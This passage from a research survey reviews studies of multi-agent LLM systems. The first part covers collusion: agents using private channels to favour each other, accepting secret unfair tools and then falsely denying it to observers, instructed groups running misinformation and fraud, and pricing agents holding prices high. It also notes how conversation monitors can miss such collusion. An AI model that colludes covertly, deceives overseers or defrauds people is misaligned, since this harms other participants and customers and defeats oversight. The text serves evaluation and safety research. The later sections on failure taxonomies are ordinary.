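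Most of the recent experiments on collusion therefore use environments built for the purpose. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which agents share a task with a numerical score, such as scheduling meetings so that as many people as possible can attend. Each agent holds private information, so no agent can solve the task alone. The agents communicate through "blackboards", shared message boards that record everything, and the researcher decides which agents can use which board. To add a private channel, the researcher adds a board that only two agents can use.

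### Regret and coalition advantage

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used Terrarium to build a test for collusion. The agents first discuss a task over several rounds, then each commits to a choice. The tasks are allocating software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments. In each one, the team's reward is the sum of the rewards credited to individual agents:

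F(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x)

where x is the full list of choices. Overall regret is the gap between the best possible team reward and the one the agents obtained, F(x*) − F(x). The researchers rescale it so that tasks of different sizes are comparable.

They also calculate a regret for each agent. This is the most that agent i could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn:

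δᵢ = max rᵢ(own choice changed, others fixed) − rᵢ(x)

A coalition is a group of two or more agents that may be colluding. Its advantage is the average δ of the agents outside the coalition minus the average δ of those inside. A positive value means the outsiders, on average, fell further short of what they could have achieved than the members did.

A small invented example shows how the two measures differ. Agents A, B and C can each take one of three tickets or none. If two agents take the same ticket, neither earns anything for it. Otherwise they earn these rewards:

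| Agent | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The team does best when C takes ticket 1, B takes ticket 2 and A takes ticket 3. Suppose A and B form a coalition.

| What happens | A | B | C | Team reward | Overall regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents choose the best plan | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
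| A claims ticket 1, and C takes ticket 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| A claims ticket 1, and the pair falsely tells C that ticket 3 is gone | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

When C takes no ticket, it could have earned 3 by taking ticket 3, so its regret is 3. A and B could not have done better by changing their own choices, so their average regret is 0 and the coalition's advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

When A claims ticket 1 and C takes ticket 3, the coalition earns 13 instead of 10 and C loses 6, but coalition advantage stays at 0. Each agent's regret is calculated with the others' choices held fixed, and C chose the best ticket left. Coalition advantage can therefore miss a pair that takes the best work for itself. Overall regret does include the loss, but an honest planning mistake would increase it in the same way. The researchers therefore compare runs with and without a private channel and also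 examine the messages.

Nakamura and colleagues describe partial collusion with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The coalition behaves as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × team reward + λ × coalition's own goal

If that goal is the members' combined reward, the best plan in the example is worth 19 − 9λ to the coalition, and claiming ticket 1 is worth 16 − 3λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.5, so A and B would take ticket 1 only if they gave their own rewards more than half the weight. Collusion is unprompted when the agents' prompts correspond to λ = 0 but they behave like agents with a higher λ.

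### A private channel for 19 models

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models under three conditions. In the control, all agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, but their task instructions were the same and didn't suggest how to use the channel. In the prompted condition, the pair had the private channel and were told to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, with scores averaged over three versions of the question.

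| Change from the control | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A rise in 11 of the 19 models is close to what chance would give. If a private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 models would show a rise 32% of the time. The chance of 15 or more is about 1%, so the instruction to favour the pair very probably had a real effect.

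The paper's tests also distinguish collusion in communication from collusion in action. Without prompting, the private channel raised the average judge score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but its interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is consistent with no effect or a small decrease (one-sided p = 0.25). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as appearing mainly in communication.

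The researchers then expanded GPT-4.1-mini's runs from 10 random seeds to 50. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They rightly call this result exploratory, because they chose the model after it had already shown a large increase, and the 50 seeds seem to include the 10 that led them to choose it. Both make the result look stronger than it is. An effect of the size they measured would need roughly 75 paired runs per model for an 80% chance of detection, so 10 seeds were too few to say which individual models collude.

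The rise in the judge score is statistically solid, but some of it may reflect ordinary cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, an agent names the task it wants, agrees that its partner should take another, and writes "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The same message would make sense on the public channel. On the judge's simplest scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and an average rise of half a point doesn't show that the agents went beyond that. In the prompted example, by contrast, one agent proposes nudging the others so that the pair can avoid the heavy work.

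The judge agrees reasonably well with human raters on its simplest question. Three people rated 36 conversations, and the judge's ranking correlated with their median rating at 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. On the two more detailed questions, about influencing or deceiving agents on other channels, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.42, but the human raters also agreed less with each other on these.

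### Collusion on paper

Some agents planned in their messages to favour each other, but their choices did not do so. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". It may happen because a pair coordinates badly or lacks the power to change the outcome. To check whether the task was too restrictive, the researchers let colluding agents running on Kimi-K2 choose first. The pair still gained no significant advantage, although better choices were available.

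In the hospital task, a coalition's success depended a good deal on its members' power. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aim, while coalitions of department agents from one hospital often did not. More aggressive instructions didn't necessarily help. In one comparison on the ticket task, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward gave a larger advantage than prompts that encouraged deception.

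Agents can also collude in their choices without sending suspicious messages. Across the 19 models, changes in judge score and changes in coalition advantage were not significantly correlated in either condition. A monitor that reads only the conversation may therefore flag harmless plans and miss a pair of agents whose choices favour each other.

The private channel also lets two agents exchange more messages, which may improve their coordination even without secrecy. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. A useful additional control would give the pair an extra channel of the same capacity that the rest of the team could read. If advantage or judge scores rose just as much with this channel, secrecy would not be the cause.

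Monitoring the private channel worked well against instructed collusion. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini, a second copy of the model read the pair's private messages and posted any plans it found to the public board. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This defence requires access to the private messages, which a team's operator would normally have but a participant from another company might not.

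### Offering agents a secret advantage

Colosseum gives agents a private channel without asking whether they want one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead asked agents whether they wanted a secret advantage. The agents played one of two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

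One tool was a private channel to another player, and the other was a set of secret strategic hints for both partners. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it named a partner, and the tool became active only if that partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, still as private and exclusive but without mentioning unfairness. They also tested four newer models. The table shows acceptance rates for the two models that had refused and for the newer ones.

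| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model's refusal of a tool described as unfair is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same tool without that description, and a real attacker would have no reason to use the word "unfair". When the offer included explicit ethical warnings, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models in the main experiment.

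Accepting an offer did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of hints, but only 3% of these offers produced an active tool, because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused every invitation.

The researchers let four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play full games to see what active tools did. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 80% of their private messages revealed cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. The hint tool is less informative about what agents do on their own, because the hints directly told partners not to challenge each other. These models are also small, so the games do not show how the newer models in the table would use a channel.

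Zeng and Rudzicz also checked whether the four newer models would admit having accepted a tool. They asked each agent for a public report, telling it either that the observer could check the record or that the observer would see only the report. In 72 of 456 cases, an agent falsely denied accepting a secret tool, nearly always when the observer could not check. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it in every report that could not be checked, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied having accepted some fair tools, so its denials do not show that it was specifically hiding collusion.

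### Groups with instructions to deceive

The collusion simulations with the most agents take place on imitation social networks. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) used OASIS, an open simulator that can support up to a million users. Although OASIS comes from the CAMEL-AI community, its agents see posts selected by a recommendation system and then post, comment, share or follow, rather than converse as instructor and assistant.

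The usual simulation had 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers told the malicious agents that they belonged to a group trying to spread as much misinformation as possible. In a second scenario, the malicious agents promoted dishonest sellers on a shopping site. The researchers compared two kinds of group. In one, a leader assigned tasks, while in the other, members recognised each other's posts and decided for themselves how to support them. Groups without a leader spread more misinformation and made more money, which the researchers attribute to their more varied behaviour.

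They also say that coordination in these groups emerged without explicit programming. This is true of particular tactics, such as agreeing with each other in the comments to make a false story look widely believed. But the prompt gave the agents a common goal, suggested working with other members and explained how the recommendation system ranked posts.

After the platform put warning labels on their posts, the malicious agents wrote many more new posts and worded them more carefully. GPT-4 also searched for malicious accounts to ban, and its accuracy fell from about 95% in an early round to 91% in a later one. Accuracy is a generous measure here because 90% of the users were honest at the start, so a detector that flagged nobody would have scored 90% then.

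In a follow-up, *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added private messages to OASIS and studied financial fraud. Ten malicious agents tried to persuade 100 others to send them money. When the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41% of the others if they could coordinate privately and 17% if they could not. The paper's results for DeepSeek-V3, in what appears to be the same set-up, range from 11% to 18%, so results vary considerably between runs, but by less than the 24-point difference for DeepSeek-R1.

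Most tested models carried out the fraud without objection. Llama-3.1-405B often took no action, but the next most cautious model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. The fraud's success also depended on which model the targets ran on. Malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of targets running on Qwen2.5-32B, 4% of those on Qwen2.5-72B and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3.

The fraud study also used MAST to label the colluding agents' failures. The most common were repeating steps, not stopping when they should and drifting from the task. DeepSeek-R1 had fewer of these failures than the other models. A team with a harmful goal can break down for the same reasons as any other team, and a model that avoids these failures is more dangerous in such a team.

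### High prices without an agreement

In pricing experiments, each agent is supposed to earn as much as it can for its own firm, so the agents have no common goal to betray. Economists instead compare the agents' prices and profits with those calculated for two cases, one in which each firm responds only to its rivals' current prices and one in which a single monopolist sets the prices.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer that started this line of work. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could not send each other messages, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, its prices rose further, which suggests that the agents kept prices high partly to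 avoid retaliation.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect that depended on the wording of the instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the prompt stressed protecting profits, but in only 29% when it mentioned exploration and undercutting. The average price under the second prompt was below the competitive level.

Follow-up studies have tested whether high prices persist when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit and to 7% when one had less market data. With five sellers, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference.

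In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four inexpensive models in markets with four firms. When all four firms used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek's model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so high prices alone are not evidence of successful collusion. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion, which agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result on model size.

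Agents can also divide a market between them. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), earlier work by Lin and colleagues found that firms selling several products came to specialise in different ones, again without exchanging messages.

### Do the agents only follow the scenario?

One could object to all these experiments that the agents merely play a part the researchers wrote for them, and this is largely true of the social-network simulations, where the prompt names the goal and the accomplices. Those simulations measure what instructed agents can do and whether safety training makes them refuse, but they cannot show that agents would form such groups by themselves.

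The objection is weaker for pricing. A real shop could easily give the instruction "Maximise long-run profit", and customers pay the higher price whether or not the agents intended to collude. Garra's two prompts show that the scenario still matters, but neither contained a request to coordinate.

In the secret-tool games, an agent might reasonably assume that a tool offered by the game's designer is part of the game, especially in Liar's Bar, where lying is allowed. Zeng and Rudzicz partly tested this by removing any mention of the designer while still calling the tool unfair. Of the ten models that had accepted the standard offer of a channel, eight still accepted at least 96% of the time, while GPT-4.1 fell to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B to 0%. They also removed the instruction to maximise points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints then fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100%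 to 24% for the hints and to 68% for the channel. The other ten models answered almost exactly as before. The scenario therefore explains some models' choices much better than others'.

The neutral offers are harder to interpret because an agent may see nothing wrong with accepting a private channel if nobody says it is unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz still count refusal as the right response throughout. They found that the two models that refused the standard offer accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools only 0% to 37% of the time under the same neutral wording. This makes blind compliance unlikely, but it does not show that the models understood the harm to other players.

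Colosseum's unprompted condition is the best answer to the objection, because its agents had a cooperative task and no hint that they should favour each other. It also provides the weakest evidence of harmful action. The researchers still chose which agents to pair and supplied their communication channel, whereas the OpenAI agents that coordinated in 2026 did so outside any experiment on collusion.

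## Whether the findings hold for other models, tasks and systems

A finding about one group of agents helps predict the behaviour of another only if it holds when the library, model or task changes. The rankings of libraries under attack did not hold under such changes. The best test for ordinary breakdowns comes from Cemri and colleagues, who ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with several models. Their data can be used to compare the libraries on the same model, or the models within the same library.

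### Changing the library, then the model

When all agents used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues attribute the first difference to MetaGPT's written procedures, which they say keep its agents close to the specification, and the second to ChatDev's separate phases for review and testing. This is plausible, but the two libraries differ in their prompts, roles and turn-taking, so the comparison shows that the choice of library affects failures but not which part of the library is responsible.

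If the designs alone produced this pattern, it should reappear with other models. The group also ran each library 100 times with each of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B. The first four rows of the table give the number of runs in which the o1 judge found a particular failure mode. The last three rows give the total number of labels in a category, so they can exceed 100.

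| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| All system design labels | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| All inter-agent misalignment labels | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
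| All task verification labels | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |

The first row counts runs in which the agents did not recognise that they should stop. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT lowers the count from 94 to 3 with Qwen, but only from 97 to 76 with CodeLlama, so no single number describes the effect of the library. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Someone who studied only ChatDev would conclude that the model hardly matters, while someone who studied only MetaGPT would attribute the failure to the model.

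A likely reason is that ChatDev's agents have to notice for themselves that a discussion is over, which neither model did reliably. MetaGPT's run ends when the last role finishes, so a model that can work through the sequence has little chance to continue too long. CodeLlama apparently could not work through it, since it repeated steps in 99 of its 100 MetaGPT runs. The ChatDev figures are also so close to 100 that a weaker model could hardly have done worse.

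With Qwen, MetaGPT's fixed sequence partly replaced the failure to stop in time with stopping too early. Its runs stopped too early 47 times, compared with once in ChatDev.

The verification result from GPT-4o does not hold for every model. With Qwen, MetaGPT had about 4.5 times as many verification labels as ChatDev, but with CodeLlama it had slightly fewer. Its advantage in coordination was almost absent with Qwen but present with CodeLlama. The only difference found with all three models was that MetaGPT had fewer design failures, and with CodeLlama that difference was just 16%.

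The total number of failure labels changes more consistently than the counts for individual failure modes. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cuts the total by 63% in both libraries, and replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cuts it by 27% with one model and 28% with the other. Four combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the labelled failures differ greatly in how harmful they are. Still, a developer who changes the model has more reason to expect fewer failures overall than to expect the same mix of failures.

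### Changing the task

Cemri and colleagues also compared AG2 across three sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM), multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The figures are labels per run.

| Questions | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.23 |
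| MMLU | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 3.07 |

Harder questions produced more failures and a different mix of them. Misalignment made up 60% of the labels on GSM and just under 40% on the other two sets. The number of design failures more than doubled between GSM and OlympiadBench, while the number of misalignment failures fell slightly.

These figures need more caution than the ones for ChatDev and MetaGPT. The paper's text describes misalignment as much lower on GSM, but its table shows the highest rate there. The table also lists GPT-4o as the model for every task, while the paper's inventory of traces lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for GSM, GPT-4o-mini for MMLU and GPT-4o for OlympiadBench. If the inventory is right, the model changed along with the task, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

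Newer work also suggests that a team's skill at one kind of coordination is a poor guide to its skill at another. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) placed teams of identical agents in a simulated world where different jobs require different kinds of coordination. On joint construction, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the available reward, and every other language model earned at most 2%. Teams did better at some other kinds of coordination. Larger open models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

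### Labels that transfer and frequencies that do not

People sometimes confuse the claim that MAST's categories apply to new systems with the claim that the failures occur in those systems about as often as in the original data.

The kappa of 0.79 on OpenManus and Magentic-One gives the first claim decent support, because it shows that people can use the labels consistently on unfamiliar systems. It does not show that the labels cover the failures in those systems, since two annotators can agree on all 14 labels while a failure that fits none of them goes unrecorded.

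*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) measured this gap. Its 65 types of failure come from published research and from problems that developers reported on GitHub. Every MAST mode corresponds to at least one of the 65 types, but 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers inspected 50 of those failures and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them. The gap exists partly because developers on GitHub also report faults in building and maintaining a system, which MAST was never meant to cover.

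The omissions also include simple mistakes by a single agent. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, had to add categories for agents that are misled by a distractor or reason incorrectly, and for errors that result from an earlier agent's failure.

The second claim also fails outside the comparison of ChatDev with MetaGPT. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (October 2026) trained two classifiers to predict MAST labels from traces of ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the 14 modes so that rare modes count as much as common ones. The better classifier scored 0.490 on new tasks from libraries it had seen. When the researchers left one library out of the training data and tested on it, the average score fell to 0.226. The classifier mostly predicted the two most common modes in the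 libraries it had trained on.

The same study found a strong association between topology and type of failure in 851 traces (χ² = 409.9, p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). However, all the layered traces come from ChatDev, all the centralised ones from Magentic-One and all those with a shared message pool from MetaGPT. Magentic-One also worked on different tasks. Failures therefore almost certainly differ between the three groups, but the test cannot show that topology is the reason.

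Its method gives a language-model judge the system's topology, the past frequency of each failure under that topology, and a short description of typical problems. On the 851 traces, this raised the macro-F1 of a small model, gpt-mini, from 0.173 to 0.350, and that of GPT-5.4 from 0.372 to 0.399. Topology and library coincide in those traces, so the small model may have gained mostly from being given each library's failure rates. On traces from other systems with injected faults, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. Injected faults are not directly comparable with natural ones, but the smaller gain is consistent with part of the benefit coming from library-specific rates.

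The researchers built one set of 408 traces in which all four topologies run on a single library, LangGraph. They used it mainly to test whether a model can recognise the topology from a trace, which it did in 76.5% of cases. They say the characteristic failures were qualitatively similar in this set. This controlled set would be better for measuring the effect of topology than the 851 traces.

### A separate list for every system

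If the frequencies of failures depend on the system, and a fixed list misses some of them, a developer could draw up a new list for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for this called AdaMAST. Language models read a system's traces and propose three kinds of named failure, relating to the system as a whole, particular roles or the subject matter. Other steps remove duplicates and entries without evidence in the traces. Four language-model annotators then label fresh traces, and AdaMAST accepts the list once their average agreement (kappa) reaches 0.75. Otherwise, it merges, adds or redefines entries and tries again.

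The lists of failures that AdaMAST produced for six subject areas had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14. This measure is the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, so two lists of 20 entries with 5 in common would score 0.14. When the researchers sorted the entries into broad families, the overlap rose to 0.50. Systems in different fields therefore fail in broadly similar ways but differ in the details, though some of the difference may arise because models word or divide similar failures differently.

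The next table compares AdaMAST with the fixed MAST list in three uses. An agent checks its own work against the list while repairing software, a judge uses the list to pick the best of five finished attempts at a task in a computer terminal, and a program uses it to redesign a group of agents for OlympiadBench problems.

| Use | Model | Without a failure list | Fixed MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
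| Self-checks in Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Self-checks in SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Choosing among attempts by terminus-2 | GPT-5.4 as judge | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Choosing among attempts by Claude Code | GPT-5.4 as judge | 61.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Choosing among attempts by ForgeCode | GPT-5.4 as judge | 86.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Redesigning agents | GPT-5.4-mini | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

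AdaMAST did best in every row, but several of its leads over MAST are small. In SWE-agent, for example, it solved one more problem out of 50. The redesign result comes from a single search, although the final test was large, with 655 problems. In five of the six rows, the fixed list provided 40% to 80% of AdaMAST's gain, and in the other it did worse than no list.

These numbers support MAST more than its creators' new method might suggest. Its list, drawn mainly from runs of GPT-4o and older models, still helped agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because SWE-agent is a single agent, much of what makes the list useful there cannot concern teams.

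### Commercial platforms and IT operations

Many people build agents on commercial platforms such as Dify and Coze rather than in open libraries. Users of these platforms draw a workflow as a diagram of connected steps, which can call a language model, search documents, run code or choose a branch. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, examined 307 failed runs of ten such workflows, including ones for travel planning, program repair and market research.

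They traced over half of the failures to steps that involve a language model or agent, usually because the model lacked knowledge, reasoned badly or had a poor prompt. Structural faults, such as a step that does not check its input, were less common, and faults in the platform were the rarest. In 32% of runs, the failure started at a different step from where it became visible.

This seems to contradict MAST, in which system design is the largest category. Much of the disagreement arises because Ma and colleagues count a badly written prompt as a fault of the agent, while Cemri and colleagues count poor instructions as system design. Ma and colleagues also object that MAST names symptoms instead of causes, and their repair tests support this objection. A team of repair agents fixed 34.9% of the failures when told only which step was at fault, and 66.8% when also told the cause.

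Fixed workflows leave agents little room for open-ended conversation, so these systems are likely to have fewer of the misunderstandings seen in ChatDev. The study of IT incidents, which Cemri and colleagues first published with IBM in December 2025, shows more about the effect of the model. Sebin and colleagues report the share of correct causes that the agent found with each model in the study's 310 traces.

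| Model | Correct causes found | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Better models had fewer failure modes per failed run, which matches the drop in totals from CodeLlama to Qwen. The mix of failure modes again differed between models. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier messages in 24% of its traces, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Step repetition, the most frequent mode in the original data, occurred in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Such repetition is normal in this setting, because someone investigating an outage has good reason to check the same measurement repeatedly.

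These traces appear to come from a single agent with tools, but the judge still often assigned labels from the inter-agent misalignment category. One of these labels, reasoning-action mismatch, does not require a second agent. It occurred in 92% of Kimi-K2's failures and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces.

According to the post's main findings, incorrect verification was the best predictor of failure across the three models, but the closing summary lists it among the failures from which an agent can recover. Both can be true if incorrect verification is common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones, but this makes the division into fatal and harmless modes less clear.

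These tasks remained hard for later models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% for GPT-5.5 on its own version of the benchmark. It used a different procedure, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Nobody has published a MAST analysis of those runs.

### The same work without a team

Most research on multi-agent failures lacks a single-agent control with the same model, tools and budget, and such a control is hard to design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up an argument by Ao and colleagues that a team often receives more information than the single agent it is compared with, through extra searches or longer transcripts. The team may then do better because of the extra information rather than the cooperation.

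One study compared five ways of organising agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template, on 100 forecasting questions from a prediction market. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. A sample of 100 questions can only reveal large differences, so smaller ones may exist.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave 729 office-software tasks to a single agent and to a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. Both set-ups had the same model and tools.

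| Model | Set-up | Tasks solved | Tool calls | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 72.7% | 10.8 | 53 s | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planner and executor | 74.8% | 16.3 | 92 s | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 78.7% | 13.0 | 77 s | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor | 78.8% | 18.9 | 119 s | $1.41 |

The pair had the same tools and equal success but used more time and money, which counts slightly against it. Whether the pair did better also depended on the model. On tasks in GitLab, a software development platform, it was 4.3 percentage points ahead with Sonnet and 4.1 behind with Opus.

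Other studies agree on cost and mostly on results. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model played every role in a workflow in turn within a single conversation, and did as well as separate agents or slightly better. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) found that a single agent was about three times faster than a team, cost half as much and reached more consistent conclusions. The engineers who rated the reports preferred the single agent's in one scenario and the team's in the other. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which single agents matched or beat teams at multi-step reasoning when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens.

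Teams of agents outperform single agents in some comparisons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) standardised tools, prompts and computing across 260 configurations. Teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team in which an orchestrator directed agents for web search, code and files, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B. With reasoning switched on for the orchestrator, the team solved 55% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The same model using the tools directly solved 40%, and the four times larger Qwen3-32B solved 45%. With reasoning switched off, the small model solved 20% both as a team and alone.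 The team also kept a compact shared memory, while the single agent reread its full history, so some of the team's advantage may come from the memory rather than from dividing the work.

Four of the failure modes in MAST require a second agent by definition: withholding information from a colleague, ignoring a colleague's input, taking over a colleague's role and failing to ask a colleague for clarification, although an agent working alone could still ask the user. These four modes make up about 11% of all labels in the final MAST data. Repeated steps, missed stopping points, actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning and poor checks can all occur in a single agent, as the IT traces show. Working in a team may still make those failures more frequent, so the 11% does not measure the share of failures that teamwork causes.

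Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of teamwork more directly. They chose 32 tasks that one agent can solve easily with all the information, such as finding a path through a grid. Then they divided the information between two copies of the same model so that neither half was enough. For a model M and a task T,

tax(M, T) = average score alone with everything − average score as a pair

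The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of the success they had when working alone, and the best still lost some. Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls steadily as models become more capable, but their chart ranks the models by the loss itself, which makes a steady fall less informative.

In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine the two halves of the information before answering, or accepted an answer without working it out again. They needed to ask each other for information and combine it only because the experimenters had split it between them, but an agent working alone can also invent facts or skip the final check. Prompts that targeted all four problems recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so at least some of the loss came from behavior that instructions can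 change.

### General findings or artefacts of a few libraries

The best argument that these findings are general is that an agent that needs a fact held by another agent must ask for it or be told, whichever library carries the message. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, provides the most recent evidence, from more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and worked for a different person or organisation. Agents often did not contact the others unless the task named a document that one of them held. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case said that an expert's report had not been provided, although a colleague it never contacted had it. The AppWorld agents running on GPT-4o had failed to log in to a phone app for much the same reason.

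No agent in those runs checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Together with the verification failures in MetaGPT and in Gemini 3 Flash's IT work, this suggests that weak checking is not limited to the 2023 libraries. However, each agent worked in a sealed container, and often only the agent that made the claim could open the source, which is a simpler explanation for some of the missing checks.

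The opposing argument is that researchers have mostly measured older models following unusual scripts. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supply most of the MAST traces, and the same failure mode can appear in 3 of 100 runs with one library and 94 of 100 with another. Explicit roles had no significant effect on failure rates in the debates of Pitre and colleagues, so the scripts may not matter for the reason their designers gave. Most of the failure labels describe things that a single agent also does, and a single agent often does the job equally well. On this view, many failures attributed to multi-agent systems are ordinary failures of a language model on a long task, which better models are gradually reducing.

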